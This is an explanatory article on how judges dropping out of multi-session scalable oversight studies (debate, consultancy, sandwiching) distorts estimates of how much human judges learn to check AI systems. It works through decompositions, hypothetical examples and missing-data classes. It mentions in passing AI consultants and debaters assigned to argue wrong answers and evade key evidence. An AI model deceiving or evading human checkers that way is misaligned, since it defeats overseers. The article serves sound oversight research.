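# How dropout distorts estimates of judge learning in multi-session oversight studies

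## Judges, sessions and learning in oversight studies

Oversight studies measure how well people can check the work of AI systems. A researcher gives a person, called the *judge*, a question along with either help from an AI system or an argument between two AI systems, and asks which answer is correct. Researchers often bring the same judges back for several sessions, but some judges stop coming. Average accuracy may then rise because the judges have learned or because the weaker ones have dropped out, which makes it hard to tell whether judges get better with practice.

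These studies belong to research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. Developers train AI models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Once they can't, they need help, probably from AI systems they have no particular reason to trust. How well people judge in that position has to be tested. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that alignment depends on uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias that only experiments can resolve.

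If an AI system knows more than everyone, nobody can check its judges. A *sandwiching* study avoids this problem by using a task on which the system is more capable than the typical participant but less capable than an expert. Non-experts supervise the system without expert help, and experts assess how well they did only at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered questions from specialist exams, averaging 75% when they could consult a chatbot and 57% without it. The chatbot's best score on its own was 66%.

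In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose when an opponent has every incentive to expose them. In *consultancy*, the usual baseline, a single AI system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge has to question it without an opponent to point out what it leaves out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on questions about science fiction stories that the AI systems could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

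### Inside a session

A *session* is one sitting in which a judge completes a set of judgments. Sessions are numbered separately for each judge, so a judge who joins in March and one who joins in May both start at session 1.

A judge's work is mostly reading. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the judge saw a question, two possible answers and a transcript of three rounds of argument. In the interactive versions, the judge could also question the AI systems between rounds. The judge then gave each answer a probability, in steps of five points up to 95%, and wrote an explanation. The interface did not accept 50%, so the judge had to favour one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 both before and after the debate, which lets a researcher subtract what they already believed. Each task took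 about 11 minutes.

Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the answer key. Where judges give probabilities, the answer with the higher probability counts as their choice. Some researchers also score the probabilities themselves, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did with a logarithmic rule in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random each time, so one judge might face more dishonest consultants than another. To correct for this, they averaged the accuracy with honest consultants and the accuracy with dishonest ones. This works well over a whole study, but a single judge may have only a handful of consultancies of each type in one session, so the judge's score can vary widely for reasons unrelated to skill.

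Researchers run several sessions per judge, although one would be simpler, partly because judges need training. Khan and colleagues gave their judges 24 easier questions in the first week, showing them the right answer after each, and 24 hard questions in the second week without showing them the answers. More sessions also yield more data from each judge, which matters when good judges are scarce. The study's main test used 953 judgments from 21 people, or about 45 each. Finally, people who check AI output for a living will have done it many times, so researchers who want to forecast how well they will do need to know how far judges improve and when they stop improving.

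How much judges can improve presumably depends on whether they get feedback. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question because they wanted participants to find out which strategies worked. Khan and colleagues withheld it after training to reduce learning effects. Judges probably still learn something without feedback, since they can get used to the interface and the debaters' habits.

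### Why judge learning matters

If judges improve with practice, a study of first-time judges will underestimate how well a protocol (the rules under which the judge and the AI systems interact) works. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed each human judge a single debate, so that no debate could affect the next. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy brought no improvement. These results cover only first-time judges, so they don't show how the same people would perform in their twentieth debate or consultancy.

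Judges might improve more with practice in consultancy than in debate. Khan and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their consultancies and found that in 74% of them, the questioner had failed to draw the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Knowing what to ask seems like a skill that people can learn. This evidence is only suggestive, because in some of these consultancies an AI model asked the questions and the human judge just read the result. If judges do improve at different rates under the two protocols, the protocol that works better on the first day may not still be better after a month.

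Comparisons also go wrong when judges have more experience with one protocol than with the other. Bowman and colleagues had every participant finish all the questions with the chatbot before starting on the questions without it. This order is sensible because any learning would favor the unaided condition and work against the result they hoped for. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants completed an average of 8.8 debate tasks and 6.6 consultancy tasks, and debate scored ten points higher. Participants would have to learn a great deal from about two extra tasks to explain a gap that large, so the result probably stands, but a smaller gap would be open to doubt.

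The standard way to control for learning effects is to vary the order of the tasks. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a study on Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, in which half the participants ranked words first and half selected words first, to even out learning and growing familiarity with the interface. But this balances the two orders only among the participants who start. Of 101 participants, 83 remained for the selection task and 63 for the ranking task, so the researchers could no longer rely on the orders being balanced.

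Participants sometimes have less experience than the people whose job they are imitating. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants reviewed court cases with or without an AI assistant. Court staff spend about four minutes on such a case, but the researchers allowed ten because their participants were inexperienced. The extra time makes up for slowness, but may not make up for other differences between a novice and someone who does this work every week.

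Overstating how much judges learn can lead an organisation to expect too few errors from its own staff. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the mathematical guarantees for a human checking an AI system's claims depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. An organisation might estimate its human error rate from the judges in session 5 of a study. If practice made those judges good, the organisation can train its own staff to the same level. But if they are good because the poor judges had quit by then, ordinary staff with the same training will make more errors than the organisation planned for.

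### Where judges come from

Oversight studies draw on three kinds of judge pool, and people enter and leave each of them differently.

*Open crowdworkers* come from platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone eligible can sign up for paid tasks. Researchers tend to screen them heavily. Rahman and colleagues, for example, began with 650 candidates on Prolific and ended up with 68 judges. Workers can leave without explanation by closing the browser tab or not logging in the next day. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Prolific study of personalised language models rather than oversight, gives a rough idea of the losses over five daily sessions. Of the 1,381 people who completed the intake survey, 234 never started the first session. Losses after that were small: 1,107 people finished session 1 and 999 finished all five, a drop of just under 10%. But participants had confirmed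 in advance that they were free on all five days, and those who finished got a bonus. A study that runs for weeks could easily lose more. The researchers also reported findings only for people who completed every session, a common practice that prevents readers from seeing how the others were doing before they left. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments and a checklist* (2021) lists the dropout rate, and any steps taken to prevent dropout, among the items that researchers should report.

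*Contractors* come through a vendor, a company that recruits and vets them. Khan and colleagues used a vendor called Pareto and paid $35 an hour; Bowman and colleagues used Surge AI, which also handled training and payment. Contractors probably lose more than crowdworkers by quitting halfway, since they may miss out on further work. In both studies, though, the researchers also removed some workers themselves. Khan and colleagues cut 30 workers to 21 before the main experiments, dropping those who agreed least with the other judges and those who wrote poor explanations. They later found that accuracy ranked the workers in much the same way, so the cut very likely raised the average. Bowman and colleagues instead excluded the best unaided performer in each of their two groups of five, because a sandwiching study needs people who lack the relevant knowledge. One of these two had scored 84%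 on the exam questions, when the other four in the group averaged 57%. A reader who knows only that a study used a vendor pool can therefore infer very little about which judges are missing.

*In-house* judges are staff or students at the institution that runs the study, like the 19 New York University employees, most of them undergraduate debaters, in the study by Michael and colleagues. They typically join because a researcher asks or hires them, and leave when they have exams, their contract ends or the project moves on. Some of these reasons have little to do with judging skill, so dropout for those reasons would distort estimates of learning less, but a small pool can still change a lot when two or three people leave.

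*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), an economics study, provides one fairly direct comparison of dropout on an open platform and in a university laboratory. It ran nearly the same experiment on Prolific and at Cornell University. On Prolific, 34 of the 291 people who started didn't finish, compared with 2 of 295 at Cornell, one of them because of a computer crash. Only the Prolific participants could leave early with partial pay, so the difference may not be due to the kind of person in each pool. The experiment also took a single sitting, so it is weak evidence about who comes back the following week.

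### Learning or selection

In a hypothetical study with forty judges and five sessions, average accuracy is clearly higher in session 5 than in session 1, but twenty judges have left by session 5. This is a far heavier loss than in *Tailored to you*, chosen to make the problem easy to see. Perhaps all forty judges were improving and those who left would have continued to improve, or perhaps nobody improved and those who stayed were better from the start. The averages alone are consistent with both explanations. Dropout can also hide learning, because if the best judges leave for better-paid work, the average may stay flat while everyone still in the study is improving.

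A few definitions make this more exact. The *pooled curve* is the mean accuracy at each session number, taken over whichever judges are present at it:

$$\bar a_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i \in P_t} a_{it}$$

Here $a_{it}$ is the accuracy of judge $i$ in session $t$, $P_t$ is the set of judges present in that session, and $n_t$ is their number. The problem is that $P_t$ changes between sessions, so the averages for sessions 1 and 5 are taken over different sets of people. *Within-judge learning* is the change in one judge's expected accuracy that practice causes, on questions of equal difficulty. Most readers take a rising pooled curve to show this kind of learning.

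*Attrition* is the loss of judges from a study before its last session, whether they quit or the researchers remove them. *Stayers* are judges who return for the next session, and *leavers* are judges who do not. The labels apply one session at a time, so a judge who leaves after the third session is a stayer after the first two and a leaver after the third.

Researchers outside AI safety have faced the same problem. In *A Crowdsourcing Approach To Collecting Tutorial Videos* (2016), Mechanical Turk workers took a test after watching a video about logarithms. If a video is so bad that only people who already understand logarithms finish it, its measured learning gain may be too high. The platform supplied data only for those who finished, so the researchers couldn't examine those who dropped out. Instead, they checked whether some videos had fewer finishers than chance assignment would predict.

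Even without attrition, a pooled curve can move because of practice, fatigue or changes in question difficulty. Practice includes getting used to the interface, which counts as within-judge learning here even if a researcher cares only about skill at weighing arguments. Fatigue has the opposite effect and is hard to detect. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed people through 60 pairs of short stories to watch for it, but a person who speeds up may be tired or may just have become used to the task. Difficulty is hard to hold constant because judges remember what they have read. Khan and colleagues could not reuse a question, or even a story, with the same judges, so every batch was new, and they warned that some might be harder than others. Accuracy in their non-interactive debates ranged from 86% to 92% across experiments, but they also changed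 the debaters and prompts, so that range could not be read as a learning curve even if all 21 judges had attended throughout.

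## How dropout changes a pooled learning curve

Dropout shifts a pooled curve more when more judges leave and when their performance differs more from that of the judges who stay. Simple algebra gives the exact size of the shift if nobody joins late or returns after missing a session, so that everyone in session $t+1$ was also in session $t$.

### Splitting the change in two

Let $d$ be the share of the judges in session $t$ who leave before session $t+1$. Let $S_t$ be the stayers' mean accuracy in session $t$, and $L_t$ the leavers'. The pooled mean in session $t$ combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

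$$\bar a_t = (1-d)\,S_t + d\,L_t = S_t - d\,(S_t - L_t)$$

Only the stayers turn up for the next session, so $\bar a_{t+1} = S_{t+1}$. Subtracting the earlier mean from the later one gives

$$\bar a_{t+1} - \bar a_t = (S_{t+1} - S_t) + d\,(S_t - L_t)$$

The difference $S_{t+1} - S_t$ is the stayers' own change between the two sessions. The rest, $d\,(S_t - L_t)$, is the *composition effect*, which comes from the change in who is present. It equals the share who leave multiplied by the gap in mean accuracy between stayers and leavers. Both means come from the earlier session, when the leavers were still taking part, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how they would have done later. The composition effect raises the curve if the leavers were less accurate than the stayers and lowers it if they were more accurate.

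Because the effect is a product, it is large only when many judges leave and their accuracy differs a lot from that of the rest. In an oversight study that lost 10% of its judges, about the same share as *Tailored to you* lost, the leavers would have to be about 50 points less accurate than the others to raise the curve by 5 points. If half the judges leave, a gap of 10 points is enough. The formula also works across several sessions if everyone who left before the last one counts as a leaver.

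The stayers' own change reflects luck, fatigue and question difficulty as well as learning. Suppose every judge has a true accuracy of 70%, but in session 1 half of them happen to score 75% and the other half 65%. (This is a modest amount of luck, since the standard deviation of such a judge's score over 24 questions is about nine points.) If the low scorers all quit, the stayers will fall from 75% to about 70% in session 2, although nobody has become worse at judging. The stayers' own change is −5 and the composition effect is +5, so the pooled curve stays flat at 70%. The pooled curve is therefore correct in this case, and the stayers' own change wrongly suggests a decline in skill. The split is always arithmetically correct, but it describes scores, which are a noisy measure of skill.

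Economists use the same arithmetic to find out whether a country's firms have become more productive or whether the unproductive ones have just closed. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) weights each firm by its market share, so it must also account for business moving from weaker surviving firms to stronger ones. Something similar happens in oversight studies if the researcher averages over judgments instead of judges. For example, if one judge is 80% accurate, another is 60% accurate, and each answers 20 questions, together they get 70% right. If the better judge answers 30 questions in the next session and the weaker one answers 10, they get 75% right, although both attended and neither improved. The pooled curve here avoids this problem by calculating each judge's accuracy first and then averaging across judges.

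### A rise without any learning

A hypothetical study starts with 50 strong judges, who are 80% accurate, and 50 weak judges, who are 60% accurate. None of them learns anything during the study. After session 1, 10 strong and 30 weak judges leave. After session 2, another 8 strong and 12 weak judges leave.

| Session | Strong judges | Weak judges | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 70.0% |
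| 2 | 40 | 20 | 73.3% |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 76.0% |

The stayers' own change is zero at both steps, so the composition effect must account for the whole 6-point rise. After session 1, 40% of the judges leave. The 60 stayers averaged 73.3% in that session and the 40 leavers averaged 65.0%, so the effect is 0.4 times the 8.3-point gap, or 3.3 points. After session 2, a third of the remaining judges leave. These leavers averaged 68.0% in that session and the stayers averaged 76.0%, so the effect is a third of the 8-point gap, or 2.7 points.

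Six points would be a large amount of learning, more than half the gap that Khan and colleagues found between debate and consultancy. The curve also has the shape people expect of a learning curve, with a larger gain at first and a smaller one later. It flattens here because a smaller share of the judges leave after session 2 and the gap between stayers and leavers is slightly narrower. A researcher who knew which judges were weak could restore the flat line by giving more weight to the few weak judges who remained.

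### When learning doesn't show

With the departures reversed, 30 strong and 10 weak judges leave after session 1, and 12 strong and 8 weak judges leave after session 2. This time, every judge gains 3 points a session from practice.

Session 2 has 20 strong judges at 83% and 40 weak ones at 63%, for a pooled mean of 69.7%. Session 3 has 8 strong judges at 86% and 32 weak ones at 66%, for a pooled mean of 70.0%. Over the three sessions the pooled mean goes from 70.0% to 69.7% to 70.0%, and most readers would conclude that practice does nothing.

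At the first step, the stayers gain 3 points. They had averaged 66.7% in session 1 and the leavers 75.0%, so the composition effect is 0.4 × −8.3, or −3.3 points, and the pooled mean falls by 0.3 points. At the second step, the stayers gain another 3 points. They had averaged 67.0% in session 2 and the leavers 75.0%, so the composition effect is a third of −8, or −2.7 points, and the pooled mean rises by 0.3 points.

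This can happen whenever people leave because they have become good at the task. Some tutoring software moves students on to new material once they reach a set standard, so the fastest learners supply the fewest attempts. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on one such tutor, in which splitting apparently flat curves by type of student revealed learning in about 70% of the skills. An oversight project that promotes its best judges to other work would create the same pattern.

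### Four questions about learning

So far every judge has learned at the same rate. When judges learn at different rates, it matters whose learning the researcher measures. In the first pattern of departures, mostly weak judges leave. If strong judges now gain 4 points a session and weak judges gain 1, the pooled curve goes from 70.0% to 76.3% to 82.8%. A researcher might want any of four numbers from this study.

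| Target | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning among stayers | How much do judges who come back gain from one session to the next? | 3.0 points, then 3.4 |
| Learning among completers | How much do judges who finish the whole study gain? | 6.8 points |
| Learning among all recruits, had they continued | How much would practice improve everyone who signed up? | 5.0 points |
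| Accuracy of the retained pool | How good are the judges whom the project still has? | 82.8% in session 3 |

*Learning among stayers* is useful for deciding whether to run one more session with the people who would attend it. Because the group changes at every step, the sum of the gains doesn't measure any one group's progress. In the example, the gains sum to 6.4 points, which isn't the average gain of the completers or of the full hundred.

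*Completers* are judges who finish every planned session. Because they are the same people throughout, a researcher can measure their gain without making assumptions about anyone else. That gain is a good guide to how much a training programme helps people who finish it. It may be a poor guide for a new recruit, since nobody knows in advance who will finish. In the example, completers gain more than the average recruit because strong judges learn faster and most completers are strong.

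*Learning among all recruits, had they continued* is what an employer would want to know before training its own staff, who can't simply drop out. It is also the hardest of the four to estimate, because the judges who left have no later scores. In the example, all hundred judges would have averaged 75.0% in session 3. An employer who relied on the pooled figure of 82.8% would expect about 17 errors per hundred judgments, but the staff would make 25.

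A project manager who plans to keep recruiting from the same platform on the same terms cares about the *accuracy of the retained pool*, regardless of whether it rose because people learned or because weak judges left. The pooled curve is the right one for forecasting that accuracy, and correcting it for dropout would make the forecast worse. But the forecast holds only if the manager's project loses judges in the same way as the study did. A bonus for finishing, for example, might keep weak judges who would otherwise have left.

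The pooled curve is a safe measure of learning if no judges drop out. It also matches the change among judges who stay if, at each session, those who stay and those who then leave have the same mean score. Even then, it may not show how much all recruits would have improved had they stayed, because judges with the same score at one session may improve at different rates.

Medical statisticians draw similar distinctions, because patients in long studies both drop out and die. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* uses data on Swedish twins aged 80 or over, whose lung function researchers planned to measure every two years. Of the measurements, 24% were missing because of death and 27% because of dropout, often because a person had trouble using the instrument. The goal was to estimate the average lung function of everyone still alive at each visit,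 including people who had stopped attending. A project manager likewise has to distinguish judges who have quit from those who miss a session through illness and still belong to the retained pool. If many judges are only temporarily absent, the mean over those present may be inaccurate even for the manager's purpose.

Other medical analyses estimate what would have happened if nobody had died. According to *Accommodating informative dropout and death*, random-effects models, which treat people as draws from a common distribution, can implicitly fill in values for patients after their deaths. Statisticians call the resulting population an "immortal cohort". It is awkward to estimate an immune cell count for a patient who has died. A similar estimate makes more sense for judges, since someone who quit after session 2 could have done session 3, and an employer might want to know how they would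 have performed. But a researcher who fits a standard model may estimate learning among all recruits without having chosen to.

Under guidance on drug trials, researchers first choose the target and then a method that estimates it. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) lists four strategies from that guidance, which only partly match the four targets above. The *hypothetical* strategy estimates what would have happened without the interruption, as in the question about all recruits. The *while-alive* strategy uses outcomes only up to the patient's death, much as a manager counts a judge's work only until the judge leaves. A *composite* strategy treats the interruption as a bad outcome, which would suit a project that suffers when its judges quit.

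The *principal stratum* strategy resembles an analysis of completers but includes only people who would finish under every protocol being compared. In a study that compares debate with consultancy, the people who finish the debate sessions may differ from those who finish the consultancy sessions, so comparing all completers could be unfair. If each judge is assigned to one protocol, nobody can observe directly who would finish under both.

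### Average curves that match nobody

A mean curve can misrepresent how people learn even when everyone attends every session. Suppose a hundred judges begin at 60% and each jumps to 90% on discovering a useful trick, such as checking whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it. Twenty judges discover it in each of sessions 2 through 6. The pooled curve then rises in a straight line, from 60% to 66%, 72%, 78%, 84% and 90%, which looks like steady improvement even though every judge improved in a single jump.

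The psychologist William Estes warned about this in 1956, and it later became important in a long argument over the *law of practice*, the mathematical form of improvement with repetition. For decades the leading candidate was a power function, in which each further session removes a smaller proportion of the remaining error. According to Lee and colleagues, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that this shape comes from averaging over people whose own curves are closer to exponentials, in which each session removes the same proportion of the remaining error.

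In a hypothetical study, every judge starts with an error rate of 40%. Half the judges cut their error by 50% each session, and the other half cut theirs by 10%. The mean error rate over five sessions is then 40.0%, 28.0%, 21.2%, 17.1% and 14.4%. The mean falls by 30% after the first session, then by 24%, 19% and 16%, even though each judge's rate of improvement stays the same. The fast learners soon have little error left to remove, so the slow learners account for more and more of the average error.

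*Refining the Law of Practice* compared the candidate formulas again, using methods that account for some being more flexible than others. In a clear majority of tasks, the results favoured a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly. The dispute over these formulas is mainly about response times, so it is unclear whether the accuracy of people judging AI debates follows the same law.

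This averaging artefact is separate from the composition effect, which is zero in the example with the useful trick because nobody leaves. The curve in that example shows the average gain correctly, since each of the hundred judges improved by 30 points, but it misrepresents how an individual improves. Dropout can make the average gain wrong as well.

The shape of the curve still matters for practical decisions. If judges learn gradually, researchers might give everyone more sessions. If judges learn by discovering one trick, researchers could teach it on the first day. Drawing a curve for each judge would help distinguish these two kinds of learning, but individual scores are noisy. If a judge is right 80% of the time and answers 24 questions per session, their session scores will have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. A jump of 30 points would probably be visible, but a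 jump of 10 could easily be luck.

### Replacement judges and waves

If a project replaces judges who drop out, it matters whether the researcher plots accuracy by session number or by *wave*, a calendar period of data collection such as a month. A single wave then includes both judges in their first session and judges in their third or fourth.

Wave averages need one more term. Let $e$ be the newcomers' share of the judges in the later wave and $N_{w+1}$ their mean accuracy in it. For two consecutive waves,

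$$\bar a_{w+1} - \bar a_w = (S_{w+1} - S_w) + d\,(S_w - L_w) + e\,(N_{w+1} - S_{w+1})$$

This is Melitz and Polanec's formula for firms, applied to judges with equal weights. It compares leavers with stayers in the earlier wave and newcomers with stayers in the later one, because those are the only waves that include both groups being compared.

In the study where nobody learns and mostly weak judges leave, suppose the project replaces its 40 leavers after the first wave with 40 recruits who are again half strong and half weak, with a mean of 70.0%. The composition effect from the leavers is still +3.3 points. The recruits are 3.3 points less accurate than the stayers and make up 40% of the pool, so they lower the average by 1.3 points, and the second wave averages 72.0%. If these recruits then drop out at the same rates as the first group did after session 1, and the project refills the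 pool again, the third wave averages 73.2%. Grouped by each judge's session number, the same data still give 70.0%, 73.3% and 76.0%, so the replacements hide part of the false improvement in the wave averages without removing it.

Replacing judges who leave can also hide real improvement. Suppose all judges start at 70% and gain 3 points with every session, and that a random 40% leave after each wave and are replaced by beginners. Averaging by session number gives the correct curve: 70%, 73%, 76%, 79%. Averaging by wave gives 70.0%, 71.8%, 72.9%, 73.5%, and the curve levels off at 74.5% because in the long run the average judge has only one and a half sessions of experience. Every judge is still improving, but a researcher looking at the wave averages might conclude that judges stop improving after a few months.

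How much of this the researcher notices depends on the comparison group. Between the first two waves, the stayers gain 3 points and the newcomers lower the average by 1.2, so the average rises by 1.8. An older method compares everyone with the average of the earlier wave. Under that method, the newcomers contribute nothing because they score 70%, the same as that average, and the stayers contribute 1.8 points instead of 3. The total is the same, but the method understates learning by 40%. In economics, Melitz and Polanec found that the older methods mismeasured the contribution of firms opening and closing by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth in data on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000.

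Better recruits can also raise a wave's average score even if no judge learns. *Age‐Dependent Traits* analyses breeding in oystercatchers, a long-lived shorebird, and finds that older birds can do better on average either because individuals improve or because better birds join the breeding population later. Average scores in an oversight project could rise in the same way if the project tightens its entry test in the third month.

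Plotting by session number doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a hundred judges attend three waves and score 70% in each, and a hundred recruits who score 80% join in the last wave. The recruits have attended only one session, so the mean for session 1 is 75%, while sessions 2 and 3 include only the original judges and average 70%. The curve drops by 5 points, although no judge quit or got worse. A separate curve for each intake would show two groups with different starting levels and no decline in either.

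## Why judges leave and how those who stay differ

A researcher can calculate the composition effect without knowing why anybody left. Estimating what the leavers would have learned is harder, because it depends on whether their reasons for leaving were related to the scores they would have earned later. The statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data on this basis in 1976, and statisticians still use his classes.

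### Rubin's classes of missing data

For one judge, let $Y_{\text{obs}}$ be the scores the researcher has, and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ the scores the judge would have got in the sessions they missed. Let $D$ stand for leaving.

Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance of leaving depends on neither:

$$P(D \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = P(D)$$

Some dropout is unrelated to how well judges perform, as when a fault in a vendor's payment system locks out a random tenth of them. The pooled learning curve gets noisier because fewer judges contribute to it, but it isn't biased up or down. *The joint contribution of participation and performance to learning functions* (Steyvers and Benjamin, 2019) illustrates this with simulated learning curves for 100 people. Random dropout left the average curve unbiased, but the curve shifted considerably when people with lower performance ceilings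 were more likely to quit.

Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of leaving may depend on the scores the researcher has, but not on the missing ones once those are known:

$$P(D \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = P(D \mid Y_{\text{obs}})$$

Suppose a researcher can't afford to keep every judge, so she invites back all those who scored at least 70% in session 1 and a randomly chosen half of the rest. Statisticians would call the lost data "missing at random", which is a misleading name because only low scorers are dropped, and this raises the pooled learning curve. But the low scorers who return are a random sample of all low scorers, so she can use their results to estimate how the others would have done.

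Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance of leaving depends on the missing scores even after the researcher accounts for the known ones. This is called *informative dropout*. For example, suppose two judges have identical records after session 1, each with a score of 65%. One has begun to notice how dishonest debaters avoid awkward evidence and comes back, while the other is still as confused as at the start and quits.

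Suppose fifty judges each score 60% in session 1, and in session 2 half would reach 70% while the other half would stay at 60%. If 25 judges leave by chance, the remaining 25 should average about 65%, which is what all fifty would have averaged. If the 25 who leave are the ones who would have stayed at 60%, the rest average 70%, and a researcher who treats them as typical would overestimate the session 2 average by 5 points. The session 1 scores are the same in both cases, so no test of those scores can distinguish them.

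Whether scores are missing at random also depends on what the researcher records. If the judges had rated their own understanding after session 1, and those ratings fully explained who quit, the scores would be missing at random in any analysis that used the ratings. If a vendor removes judges based on a test it never shares, the researcher can't treat the scores as missing at random, because they lack the test results that determined who was removed.

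### Level, learning rate, luck and outside causes

Knowing what the leavers have in common helps predict which way dropout will move a learning curve, because Rubin's classes don't determine the direction. The table gives four hypothetical studies, each with a hundred judges who average 70% in session 1. In each study, half the judges leave before session 2, but the hundred would have gained an average of 2 points if all had stayed.

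| Who leaves | How the judges differ | Change in pooled curve | Stayers' own change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker half | Half are 75% accurate and half 65%; everyone gains 2 points | +7 | +2 |
| The slower learners | All are 70% accurate; half gain 4 points and half gain nothing | +4 | +4 |
| The unlucky half | All are 70% accurate, but half score 75% and half 65% by chance; everyone gains 2 points | +2 | −3 |
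| A random half | No relevant difference; everyone gains 2 points | +2 | +2 |

Only the stayers' own change is right when judges leave because of their *level*, and only the pooled curve is right when they leave after an unlucky session. The session 1 scores are the same in both studies, with half the judges at 75%, half at 65%, and the low scorers gone. To choose the right measure, a researcher has to know how much of the gap between the two groups was luck, and one session of 24 questions can't show that for any individual judge.

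Dropout related to the rate of learning makes both measures misleading. Stayers and leavers have the same score in session 1, so the composition effect is zero and the whole 4-point rise counts as learning. The stayers did learn that much, but an employer who expected the same gain from all recruits would expect twice the true average gain. This is the only one of the four studies with informative dropout, since session 1 scores don't distinguish slow learners from fast ones.

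In practice, a judge's skill level can also cause informative dropout. A judge who finds the task hard knows more about their own ability than a noisy score shows. If two judges both score 70% and the one who was mostly guessing quits, that judge's later scores are not missing at random, even if neither judge would have learned anything.

Many outside causes of dropout, such as exams, illness or a new job, do not distort the learning estimate. Exams, for example, probably remove good and bad student judges at similar rates. A better job may not, because employers may want careful readers, who also make good judges. If so, better judges are more likely to leave, which lowers the pooled curve even though the cause lies outside the study.

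### Quitting and removal

Researchers and vendors also remove judges, and the timing matters as much as the rule. A qualification test before session 1 changes which judges the study describes, but it can't create a composition effect, because the people who fail never appear on the curve. The same test between sessions 1 and 2 raises the curve. Khan and colleagues removed judges before their main experiments, so a curve would include the resulting jump only if it started with their earlier work.

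Platforms screen workers before a study begins. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) was a study open only to Mechanical Turk workers whose previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work. A filter like this probably reduces the distortion from later dropout, because the workers who pass it differ less from one another.

Removal is easier to analyze in one respect, because it follows a rule. If the rule uses recorded scores and the researcher has them, the removed judges' later scores are missing at random. A strict cut-off still causes a problem, because no low scorers remain from whom to estimate how the removed judges would have done. Promotion also follows a rule, but it takes the best judges, and the researcher may learn only that they are no longer available. Without the vendor's criterion, the researcher may be unable to tell promotion or removal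 from quitting.

Workers may also quit because they expect to be removed. Hata and colleagues tested this by asking people to check short descriptions of images. Each task had 58 yes-or-no questions, including three attention checks with known answers. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 attention checks that they got right. If the rating fell below a threshold, the researchers rejected the task unless the worker had answered all three of that task's checks correctly. The threshold was 96% for some workers and 70% for others, and only some workers in each group could see their rating.

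The threshold had no significant effect on accuracy. Among workers who could see their ratings, accuracy averaged 95.2% with the high threshold and 93.6% with the low one. But the threshold had a large effect on who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced a visible 96% threshold, 200 stopped once their rating dropped below it. With a visible 70% threshold, almost everyone kept working after a dip, and many brought their ratings back above 96%.

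Hata and colleagues concluded that people withdraw from tasks that demand more than their natural level of accuracy. Luck must also have contributed, because the 96% threshold allowed only one mistake in 30 checks. A worker who is right exactly 96% of the time will make two or more mistakes in about a third of such runs, so almost any worker at that level would eventually fall below the threshold. Some of the 200 were probably accurate enough for the job and quit after an unlucky run.

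An oversight study that shows judges a running score next to a pass mark could lose people in the same way. The pooled curve would rise if the leavers were weaker judges, and the estimate of the stayers' own change would be too low to the extent that the leavers had been unlucky.

### Crowdworkers who stay for months

The same paper contains some of the best evidence on whether long-serving crowdworkers improve. Hata and colleagues analysed three large labelling projects on Mechanical Turk, in which workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. Their main measure of accuracy was whether a majority of other workers judged the work correct. The researchers' own verdicts matched the majority's on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items.

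Average accuracy barely changed, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for image descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. But the time workers took per check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. For workers who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, the average over their first five tasks predicted accuracy in the last tenth of their work with a mean error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the overall average for everyone.

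Judges of AI debates may not behave like this. If they did, nearly all of a rise in their pooled curve would come from selection, but these accuracy figures cover only workers who completed at least 100 tasks. Those workers made up about 25% of the people describing images, 6% of those writing questions and 5% of those checking them. The figures show that people who stay a long time are stable, but they are little evidence about people who left after ten tasks. In the threshold experiment, fewer than 10% of workers were still working by the 50th task, a little over three hours in, so the great majority left no long record.

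The researchers' plots could also hide early learning. They measured time as a percentage of each worker's total output, so for a worker who completed 349 image descriptions, the median, the first five take up less than 2% of the horizontal axis. The researchers noticed that many workers had a very brief learning curve over the first few tasks and then levelled off. In an oversight study with five sessions, that early period might make up most of the data. A simple task, such as checking whether zebras have stripes, also leaves much less to learn than cross-examining a dishonest consultant.

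### Who keeps playing on Lumosity

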